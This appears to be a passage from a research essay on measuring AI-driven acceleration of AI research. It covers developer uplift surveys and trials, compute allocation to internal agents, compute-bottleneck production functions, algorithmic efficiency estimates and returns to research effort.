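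Low-value code is also the main threat to Kwa's original estimate, because AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.8 leaves a 4.4-fold rise and lowers the estimated uplift to 2.1. Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the growth. He points out that output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times its old level between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, even though AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period and the newer models did not seem much wordier.

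People also write programs they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush objected that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than 8. With that figure, Kwa's formula gives an uplift of only 1.6. Researchers may also enjoy working with agents and spend more time on code than is good for the research. AI may speed up unimportant code far more than the code behind a large experiment, where mistakes are expensive.

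Kwa concluded that the uplift from coding agents alone was probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Better data would narrow the range considerably. One of his readers suggested asking an AI to delete as many lines as possible from samples of human and AI code without changing what the programs do. If it deleted a much larger share of the AI code, Anthropic could correct its line counts for the difference.

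### What staff report and what trials find

Researchers' own estimates are higher. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the extra work that researchers take on only because AI makes it easier. Anthropic thought the true increase was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have considered the exact definition or their own biases.

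Earlier figures were lower. In a previous survey, discussed in the forum thread *wunan's shortform*, heavy users of AI at the company reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. A mean so far above the median suggests a few people gave very large estimates. One participant in the thread didn't believe the numbers, citing METR's research on how badly people judge their own speed.

In a 2025 randomised trial, METR had 16 experienced developers work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected it to cut the time they needed by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

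The slowdown result is now out of date. It applied to the tools of early 2025 and to people who already knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add. How badly they misjudged AI's effect on their speed is still relevant. They thought AI had made them about 1.25 times as fast, but they worked at 0.84 times their normal speed with it, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers made the same proportional error, their 4x would really be about 2.7x, which is close to Kwa's estimate. However, Anthropic's staff have far more practice with AI, and nobody knows whether such errors grow in proportion to the uplift.

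In METR's *February 2026 progress report*, developers returning from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Both uncertainty intervals included no effect. The experiment had also become unreliable, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The remaining tasks were probably the ones where AI helped least, so the true speedup was probably larger. METR announced in February that it would redesign the experiment.

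As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it, so comparing work with and without AI becomes impossible just when the result would matter most. METR's later pilot avoided this problem by comparing two Claude models, so everyone could use AI. Its 1.8-fold speedup is therefore better evidence than the February data that uplift is rising, though it doesn't measure the total uplift over working without AI.

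In May 2026 METR criticised how Anthropic used its surveys. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had cited one to argue that Opus 4.6, and any weaker model, posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence for this because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier studies had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". More fundamentally, METR objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate it completely.

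METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that came out after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public material, including the survey and the company's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Polling 130 people addresses the complaint about sample size but doesn't correct any error that most respondents share.

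### From uplift to faster progress

Suppose the 4x were accurate. As *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* points out, speeding up the labour of AI research by a factor of five need not make the research itself five times faster, because the research also needs computing power for experiments. Redwood Research's reply to Anthropic's survey estimates how much of the speedup would get through:

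research speed = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Labour here means how many times faster the staff work, and computing power means how many times more computing their experiments get. Research goes twice as fast if both double, and about 2.15 times faster if staff work 4 times faster with the same computing power.

Redwood also assumes that only about two thirds of AI progress comes from this research. The rest comes from using more computing power to train models, which faster researchers don't speed up. Overall progress would therefore be about 1.75 times faster (⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓). To double the pace of overall progress, staff would have to work about 5.3 times faster. Kwa's lower figure of 3.5 uses the same exponents but is for doubling the speed of research alone.

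Redwood is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. The choice makes a large difference:

| Exponent for labour | Pace of progress if staff work 4x faster | Pace if staff work 10x faster | Labour speedup needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.1x | 3.7x | 3.7x |
| 0.55 | 1.8x | 2.7x | 5.3x |
| 0.3 | 1.3x | 1.7x | 21x |

Redwood did not believe the survey's 4x figure. It guessed, with low confidence, that Anthropic's staff were working as if they were 1.55 times faster overall, or 1.75 times faster in research engineering alone. By its formula, a 1.55x speedup makes progress only about 20% faster. Had Redwood believed the survey, it would have cut its median estimate of the time until an Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3 years. Such a large difference makes uplift one of the most useful quantities to measure well. Redwood recommended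 surveying employees who understand the different definitions, preferably through an outside organisation.

Anthropic's own estimate was much more reassuring. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40x if the survey figure is the right starting point. Redwood's formula implies that a 40-fold labour speedup would make progress more than five times faster, although Redwood trusts the formula only up to about 30x. The two estimates may not be comparable, because Anthropic may have meant a vaguer kind of productivity than Redwood did. Anthropic has not published the model behind its estimate.

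If the pace of progress at Anthropic has since doubled, as METR estimated in November, and AI is the only cause, then Redwood's main estimate implies that staff now work as if they were more than five times faster. Redwood and Kwa both estimated far smaller speedups for the spring's models. Uplift may have risen steeply since then, labour may matter more than Redwood assumed, or something other than AI may have contributed to the faster pace.

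Under the bottleneck forecast, results would look something like the bottom row of the table, or worse if research needs labour and computing power in nearly fixed proportions. Researchers could then become ten times as productive while progress went only 1.7 times faster. Amplification-first fits the top row much better, since the same gain would nearly quadruple the pace. The rows are hard to tell apart when the uplift is small. At an uplift of 1.55, they range from about 1.1 to 1.2 times the normal pace, a difference far smaller than the error in any current measurement. At an uplift of 10, the difference would be obvious as long as a company measured its uplift and its pace of progress over the same months.

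## How much computing power goes to internal research agents

Once agents write most of the code, researchers spend more time waiting for chips. How a company divides its computing power is therefore evidence of how much research it entrusts to AI, and of whether that research is short of labour or chips. This division is also easier to check than a survey answer, because using chips generates bills and logs. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

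An AI company has four main uses for its chips:

- training, meaning the final runs that produce the models it releases
- experiments, which test ideas before the company commits to a final run
- internal inference, which runs the company's own models for its staff and agents
- service to customers, also called external inference

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) also counts classifiers that monitor for misuse and idle chips, such as spares and those in newly installed racks.

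### Internal and external inference

An agent that reads the log of a failed run, plans the next experiment and writes its code uses internal inference at every step. If AI takes over more research, internal inference should grow. But it also tends to grow as a company gets bigger, so the raw amount is a poor indicator of that shift.

Dividing internal inference by external inference removes most of the effect of company growth. Suppose a company uses 10,000 chips for its own agents and 40,000 for customers, a ratio of 0.25. If it triples in size without changing how it works, it will use 30,000 and 120,000, and the ratio will still be 0.25. If its agents instead grow to use 120,000 chips, the ratio will rise to 1. Every chip that runs an internal agent could have earned money from a customer, so managers who accept that ratio must expect a lot from the agents' work. They also know far more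 than outsiders about how useful the agents are.

Amplification-first predicts the ratio will climb, because better agents make research more valuable than sales. Under the broad-advance forecast, most demand comes from automating work across the economy, so external inference should grow at least as fast as internal use. Under the bottleneck forecast, the ratio could rise early, but after that extra chips should go to experiments rather than more agents. The other-capability-first forecast makes no clear prediction.

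### What the companies' figures show

No leading company regularly publishes this ratio, so outsiders rely on cruder figures. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which puts the full cost at $2 billion. Outsiders didn't know how OpenAI separated research from training, so Epoch combined them into $5 billion of research and development (R&D) computing. The documents dated from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

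The final training runs of released models accounted for only about a tenth of the $5 billion. The largest of these runs was for GPT-4.5. Epoch assumed it used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and the middle of those ranges gives roughly $400 million. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, with final runs taking about 12% of R&D computing spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, unreleased models and generating training data. Experiments account for a smaller share of the actual computation than of the spending, because they leave chips waiting more often than final runs do.

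In September 2026, Anthropic published a snapshot of its R&D computing for the week of 13 to 20 July. According to IT之家, about 6% went to safety research. Anthropic considers this a conservative estimate because it excludes work that improved both safety and capabilities, and the separate computing behind its safety classifiers. Safety research also tends to need less computing than training a leading model, so the 6% is a poor measure of effort.

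Reports disagree about what the snapshot's 12% figure measures. IT之家 describes it as the share of AI-driven R&D that went to safety research, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all R&D computing that went to AI-driven R&D. If EconoTimes is right, the figure is the closest thing yet to a direct measurement of research agents' share. It would be well below the 26% of research tasks that Claude led in August, as one would expect if people still started the largest runs. If IT之家 is right, the snapshot doesn't give the agents' share. Either way, the snapshot covers a single week, so it can't show a trend, and a large run started that week could have shifted the shares. No outside check of the split has taken place.

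Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing covers longer periods but uses broader categories. The company recorded $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of the year, when revenue was $16.3 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of the computing went to R&D, and less than a third went to customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

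| Company and period | R&D computing | Serving customers | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than a third | more than 60% |

R&D took a large share of OpenAI's computing in 2024, when AI did very little research, so a large share now is not evidence of automation. Half of R&D computing could shift from experiments to agents without changing the last column. The companies also account for computing differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that customers can use both companies' models through cloud partners such as Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic pays for the computing behind those sales, but OpenAI did not before 2026, which makes the computing used to serve OpenAI's customers look smaller.

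Anthropic's spending on computing then rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is more than twice the average quarter in the first half. Revenue grew almost as fast, to $17 billion for the quarter, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Computing costs therefore rose from 55% of revenue in the first half to 58%, a figure also reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Nearly all of the increase in spending could be ordinary growth, so the total is much less useful than a ratio of internal to external inference would be.

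### The capital share of research spending

GovAI's list of metrics includes computing power's share of research spending, which economists would call the capital share:

capital share = research computing ÷ (research computing + pay of research staff)

A laboratory that spends $1 billion on researchers and $1 billion on research chips has a capital share of 50%. If it then gives most new work to agents, keeps the same staff and raises its chip spending to $4 billion, the share rises to 80%.

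We can set a lower limit on Anthropic's capital share in 2025. Epoch AI put the company's total expenses at $9.7 billion, based on projections that The Information reported that December. Subtracting $4.1 billion for R&D computing and $2.7 billion for inference leaves $2.9 billion for everything else, including salaries, offices and marketing. If all of that had gone to research staff, the capital share would have been 4.1 ÷ 7.0, or 59%. If half of it had, the share would have been 74%. The limit would be lower if the expense total left out stock-based pay.

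A rising capital share is weak evidence of automation, because it was already rising while people did nearly all the research. Companies spent a growing part of their research budgets on chips even as wages rose and computing became cheaper. The share also rises whether the extra chips run agents or larger experiments. Amplification-first predicts a shift towards agents and the bottleneck forecast a shift towards experiments, so a company would need to publish separate figures for each use to help distinguish the two.

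### The compute bottleneck

Whether more agents help depends on how easily research labour can replace computing for experiments. Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

pace = (a × L^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − a) × C^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

L is research labour, C is computing power for experiments, and the pace is the speed of progress, each expressed as a multiple of its present level. The weight a sets the importance of labour, and σ is again the ease of substitution, here between labour and computing power. When σ is 1, the formula becomes L^a × C^(1 − a). Redwood Research's formula is this case with a = 0.55.

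Suppose the weights are equal, agents raise research labour tenfold and computing stays fixed. With σ at 0.5, both exponents inside the brackets are −1. The brackets contain ½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1, which is 0.55, and the outer exponent is also −1, so the pace is 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. The other entries come from the same formula:

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.5x |
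| 10x | 1.8x | 3.2x | 4.3x |
| 100x | 2.0x | 10x | 30x |

With σ at 0.5, adding labour can at most double the pace. The ceiling disappears once σ reaches 1. As with Redwood's exponents, though, the columns are hard to tell apart when labour has only doubled.

Agents and experiments both need chips, so how a company divides its chips between them is evidence about σ. Suppose each 1% of research chips given to agents provides as much labour as today's whole staff, and experiments get the rest. Progress is then fastest when agents get 9% of the chips if σ is 0.5, half if σ is 1, and 99% if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, a company that gave agents half its chips would progress slightly more slowly than with no agents at all, because it would have fifty times the labour but only half the experiments.

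If the agents in this example became a hundred times more productive per chip, their ideal share of the chips would fall from 9% to 1% with σ at 0.5, but rise even closer to 100% with σ at 2. A company that kept moving chips from experiments to agents as the agents improved would therefore be acting as though labour could replace experiments. If the company was choosing well, this would be good evidence against the bottleneck forecast.

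The example assumes that agents can already do every part of research, which they can't yet. As they take on new tasks, their share of computing will rise from near zero under any σ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two possible effects of better technology, which can increase the research that AI does per unit of computing and shrink the set of tasks that only people can do. The paper assumes that a company divides labour and computing to get the most research done, but it leaves experiments out of the model, so it can't show whether they are the bottleneck.

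### Whitfill and Wu's opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from company data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They covered DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of staff, average pay, the rental price of chips and the amount of research computing.

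Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. When computing becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other buys much more computing per employee. In their baseline model,

ln(research computing ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing) + a constant

The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, σ, was 2.58. At that value, halving the price of computing relative to wages leads a company to use about six times as much computing per employee. Labour and computing would be good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not cap research.

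Their alternative, the frontier-experiments model, counts experiments instead of computing power. As a company's largest models grow, it may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore divide research computing power by training computing power to estimate how many experiments the company could run at nearly full scale. This model gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments brings no extra progress.

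A hypothetical example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, while the largest training run and research computing per employee both grow a hundredfold. Measured in raw computing, the price falls tenfold and companies buy a hundred times as much per employee, which implies a σ of 2. But an experiment at a fixed fraction of full scale now needs a hundred times the computing at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times more. Companies still run as many experiments per employee as before, so measured in experiments, σ is zero. The disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models.

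Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-full-scale experiments at the same value every year, and they acknowledge that the frontier-experiments estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio itself is also uncertain, since Epoch later estimated that final runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D computing. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a changing ratio could bias both.

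The baseline estimate has weaknesses that make the study more useful for identifying the crux than for choosing a side. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowered the estimate to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so a value below 1 is quite possible. Calculating the price of computing differently lowered it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as giving similar results, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that determines whether labour has a ceiling. The headcounts also included sales and operations staff, and the data end just before AI began to do much research.

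A later review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, reached a similar view from limited evidence. A software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must.

### Getting more from each experiment

The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that better researchers need less computing. They can design experiments more carefully, drop weak ideas before testing them, and try promising ones on small models first. In the CES function, this acts like an increase in computing, C. In *TasteVal*, the human experts needed 2.3 times as many chip hours as Claude Opus 5.5. If the same saving applied to all of a company's experiments, a tenfold rise in labour would speed up progress 3.7-fold with σ at 0.5, instead of 1.8-fold. However, treating the saving as extra computing may count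 the same benefit twice, because choosing experiments well is part of what research labour does.

Small experiments also let a laboratory do more research with the same chips. If it can predict full-scale results from runs a thousandth of the size, it can do a thousand experiments with the computing power of one full-scale run. But companies already extrapolate from small runs, so this eases the bottleneck only if AI improves those predictions. People who expect a bottleneck reply that some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so a company must eventually run a large test.

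More efficient software won't necessarily let a company run more experiments. If a discovery halves the computing power that every run needs, the company can run twice as many experiments of a given quality. But if it uses the saving to train a more capable final model, and useful experiments have to scale up with that model, it can run no more than before. The company could avoid this by keeping its final models at the same level for a while, at the risk of falling behind competitors.

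A company can also take chips from other uses. Stopping all final training runs would free little, since they were only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024. Customers use more, but in the first half of 2026 they accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's computing. Taking every chip away from them would have ended Anthropic's sales and, even if R&D used everything else, increased R&D computing by less than half. With ten times the labour and σ at 0.5, that increase would raise the pace from 1.8 to at most 2.6 times its present level.

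Buying chips helps more. Spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to You's estimates. Some of that growth goes to customers, and computing may not grow at the same rate as spending. But if experiments got four times the computing and labour rose tenfold, progress would be 5.7 times faster even with σ at 0.5. A real bottleneck could therefore stay hidden while companies add chips this quickly, and become obvious only when supply slows.

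Experiments are only one place where computing power could run short. A company might have plenty of good experimental results and still lack the chips to train a model that uses them.

### How the share of computing misleads

The agents' share of computing power can fall while they do more research. *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview with Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, describes each new generation of models as about three times cheaper to run. If agents used 12% of a company's chips and a new model needed a third as many chips for the same work, they could do twice as much work on 8% of the chips. The share alone would suggest that the company was using AI less. Dividing internal by external inference corrects for this if the same saving applies to customers, but not if customers respond to lower costs by using far more.

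Customer demand can change the ratio by itself. If a popular product doubles external inference, the ratio halves even though the agents do as much research as before. Rao said that Anthropic keeps a minimum amount of computing for model development even when this makes customers harder to serve. This protects R&D as a whole, but managers could still move chips from agents to training. The ratio can also rise when sales fall short of expectations, because a company may let its agents use spare chips it has already paid for.

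Waste has the opposite effect from cheaper inference, because it raises internal inference without producing any research. A hundred agents might attempt the same failing repair all night, or reread a huge codebase before every small change. Staff who don't pay for the tokens they use have little reason to stop this. Comparing inference with results, such as the number of experiments that led to a change in the next model, would help detect the waste.

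The definition of internal inference matters even more. Dean and Larsen include coding agents, evaluations and reinforcement learning rollouts (a model's attempts at practice tasks, from which it learns). A company that ran twice as many rollouts could report far more internal inference even if no agent did any research. A useful figure would have to separate research agents from rollouts.

Internal inference can also understate what agents do. An agent might use $50 of inference to plan and launch an experiment that costs $50,000, and a company would normally record the larger amount as experimental computing. Dean and Larsen propose logs that record which agent started each job. With such logs, a company could publish the share of experimental computing that agents launched, which would indicate AI-led research better than inference alone. Readers would still need to know whether a person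 chose the experiment.

These proposals come from people who want to slow AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls for regular company reports that outside auditors check, and Dean and Larsen suggest publishing one every two weeks. A limit on capabilities research would give companies a reason to relabel it as safety work or product development. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would therefore rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI.

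Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail if companies tried hard to cheat, but that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's computing power, the error could hide a rise in the agents' share from 9% to 12%, though it would hardly matter for a rise from 9% to 50%.

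## How fast algorithms improve

A company that can't buy more chips can still get more out of the ones it has if its researchers find methods that need less computation. The usual measure of this algorithmic progress is growth in compute efficiency, where a more efficient method needs less computation to reach a fixed level of performance. This measure is closer to what AI research produces than the amount of code or number of agents, so the growth should speed up if automated research is working.

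Suppose the best method of January 2024 needed 1,000 chip-days to train a model that scores 60% on some test, and the best method of January 2026 needs 125. The requirement has halved three times in 24 months, which gives a halving time of eight months:

halving time = months elapsed ÷ log₂(old computation ÷ new computation)

An eight-month halving time equals an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. Gains in efficiency multiply with gains in chips, so a company with four times the chips and methods three times as efficient can train a model as though it had twelve times the chips.

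More efficient algorithms let a company train a better model on the same chips or run more copies of the model it has. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured efficiency gains in running models. It found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, partly because of competition and cheaper hardware. The paper then looked only at open models, to control for competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about threefold a year from better algorithms.

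### From eight months to two

The standard historical estimate of training efficiency comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the scores of more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text and started from a known scaling law:

prediction error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model could remove. The other letters are constants. The paper assumed that each year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors, and estimated those factors from the data. The computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

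This method treats every company as equally skilled at any given date. But the companies with the most chips may also have the best methods, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, in which Anson Ho reviews his own and later estimates, cites a calculation by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

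The main alternative is to pick a level of capability, find each model that reached it with less training computation than any before, and draw a line through them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on risks from advanced AI, did this for many levels. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a weighted average of the slopes has the computation needed falling about 60-fold a year, or halving every two months. The median slope is 16-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Such lines often pass through only a handful of models, which can make their slopes unreliable. GPT-5, for instance, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training computation. A line through those two models alone would show a gain of about 244 million times a year.

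Two lower estimates cover narrower kinds of progress. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, the MIT researcher Gundlach held the data and model size fixed. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports experiments with small models and publicly known methods.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8x | 8 months |
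| Gundlach | Algorithms, with data and model size fixed | 1.6x | 18 months |
| Patel and Han | Public methods and data, 2019 to 2025 | 1.6x | 18 months |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10x (2x to 50x) | 4 months |
| MIRI | Matching abilities that earlier models had | 60x | 2 months |

Some of the agreement between published figures is accidental, because the figures describe quantities that needn't be equal. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months from three sources. The first is Ho and colleagues' estimate for pre-training, the second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is the figure for running models from *The Price of Progress*.

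Ho's own best guess is that algorithms become 10 times as efficient each year. At that rate, the methods behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. This is puzzling because the two models have fairly similar designs.

### Gains that grow with the number of chips

One explanation is that the efficiency gain from a single invention can grow as companies add chips. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the design they replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much computation. A later revision of the paper raises these figures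 to 7.9 and 29.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computation because the transformer's error falls faster. The error above the minimum that any model could reach is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM.

Extending these curves to the largest training runs of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' estimate implies. Two changes, the transformer and the "Chinchilla" correction, account for 88% of the gain, counted in doublings. The correction came in 2022, when researchers found that companies had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Most other inventions had small effects. Four later refinements to the transformer would have made it 3.4 times as efficient if their separate gains had multiplied, but together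 they made it only 1.3 times as efficient.

Measured efficiency can grow without new algorithms, which weakens any claim that a steady stream of discoveries caused the measured gains. If a company kept using the same modern transformer design and only trained it on more chips each year, its efficiency relative to an LSTM would appear to grow by about 63% a year. Its advantage over a simpler transformer would stay at 2 times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how an observer could mistake the growing benefit of one old invention at larger scale for a series of new ones.

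Researchers invented the transformer, and automated researchers might find something better. But part of the later gain also required more chips, and hiring more researchers, human or AI, could not have replaced those chips.

The size of this effect is very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with at most about 10¹⁷ operations, then extrapolated to budgets about a million times larger. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times. Scale also can't explain all of the progress, since Epoch AI notes a recent year when capabilities improved with little growth in training computation.

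### Better data

The other explanation for the puzzle is that companies train their models on better text. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of seven public training recipes and seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, the 2025 data was 12 times as efficient as the 2019 data, while the 2025 recipe was only 3.7 times as efficient as the 2019 recipe. Using both gave a gain of about 15 times over the whole period, or 1.57 times a year. This is less than the two separate gains multiplied together, so some of the benefit overlapped.

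Tests on small models may exaggerate the importance of data, because small models have little capacity to waste on bad text. Patel and Han also point out that much architecture work makes large training runs possible, a benefit such tests would miss.

If data is the main source of "algorithmic progress", the name is misleading, but it is still unclear whether AI can speed that progress up. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, say that a large role for data could make a self-sustaining acceleration less likely. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested were selected from the same scrape of the web, and there is a limit to how much filtering it can help. However, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt told Patel and Han that many of these improvements look like ones automated researchers could find by trial and error. An AI can filter a dataset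 in a hundred ways, train a small model on each version and keep the best. It can also write new practice material, which Patel and Han's test did not cover.

### Returns to research effort

Even if research caused all the gains, further gains might become harder to find faster than AI could add research effort. The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives an equivalent definition for steady growth, in which efficiency grows at g × r% a year if inputs grow at g% a year.

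Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that automated research would accelerate by itself if r were above 1. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, a company whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles research effort per month. The next doubling in efficiency then comes sooner if it takes less than twice as much effort as the last, which is the case when r is above 1.

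By the definition of r, efficiency doubles whenever cumulative effort grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, and the company supplies that effort twice as fast:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is 1.2, the next doubling takes 1.78 times as much effort, but the work goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.7, the doubling takes 2.69 times as much effort and 1.35 times as long.

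| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.35 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Second doubling, if the first takes 6 months | 8.1 months | 6 months | 5.3 months |
| Total time for ten doublings | 27 years | 5 years | 3.1 years |

Even if r is below 1, replacing a few thousand people with a million AI researchers could speed up progress sharply for a while, but each further doubling would take longer than the last.

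The argument also assumes that efficiency gains translate one for one into research effort. More efficient inference lets more copies run, but most estimates of r use training efficiency. More efficient training produces smarter researchers rather than more of them, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one smarter researcher is worth.

### Is r above 1?

To estimate r, Ho and Whitfill divided the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. They used OpenAI's figures from 2022 to 2025, when its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, which makes combined inputs grow about 3.2-fold a year. With efficiency growing 3-fold a year, r is the logarithm of 3 divided by the logarithm of 3.2, or 0.96.

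That is so close to 1 that the answer depends on which efficiency estimate is used. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates. Its last column shows r if AI adds research labour while the computing power for experiments stays fixed. In that case r is a third as large, because labour has one third of the weight.

| Efficiency gain per year | r | r with experimental computing fixed |
|---|---|---|
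| 1.6x | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 3x | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10x | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 60x | 3.6 | 1.2 |

Many earlier estimates of r assumed that efficiency grew 3-fold a year. Eth and Davidson pointed out that anyone who now believes the figure is 10-fold should raise those estimates considerably. But if part of the gain came from larger training runs, r should come down, because a company with a fixed number of chips would not get that part. After weighing both corrections, Ho considers a software-driven explosion less likely but still possible. The 1.6-fold estimate excludes the benefit of larger models, so it is closer to what a company short of chips could expect from algorithms, but it also excludes the benefit of better data.

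The measure of inputs is also flawed, because it counts only OpenAI's staff and chips. Language models also use ideas from academic research and other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. Academic research probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so including it would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r.

The underlying model comes from economics, where research inputs grow by a few percent a year, and it may not hold when they grow a thousandfold. It puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes. In practice, experiments take time to run, and some depend on the results of others. Ho and Whitfill therefore recommend experiments on the research process itself, such as giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing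 how much they discover.

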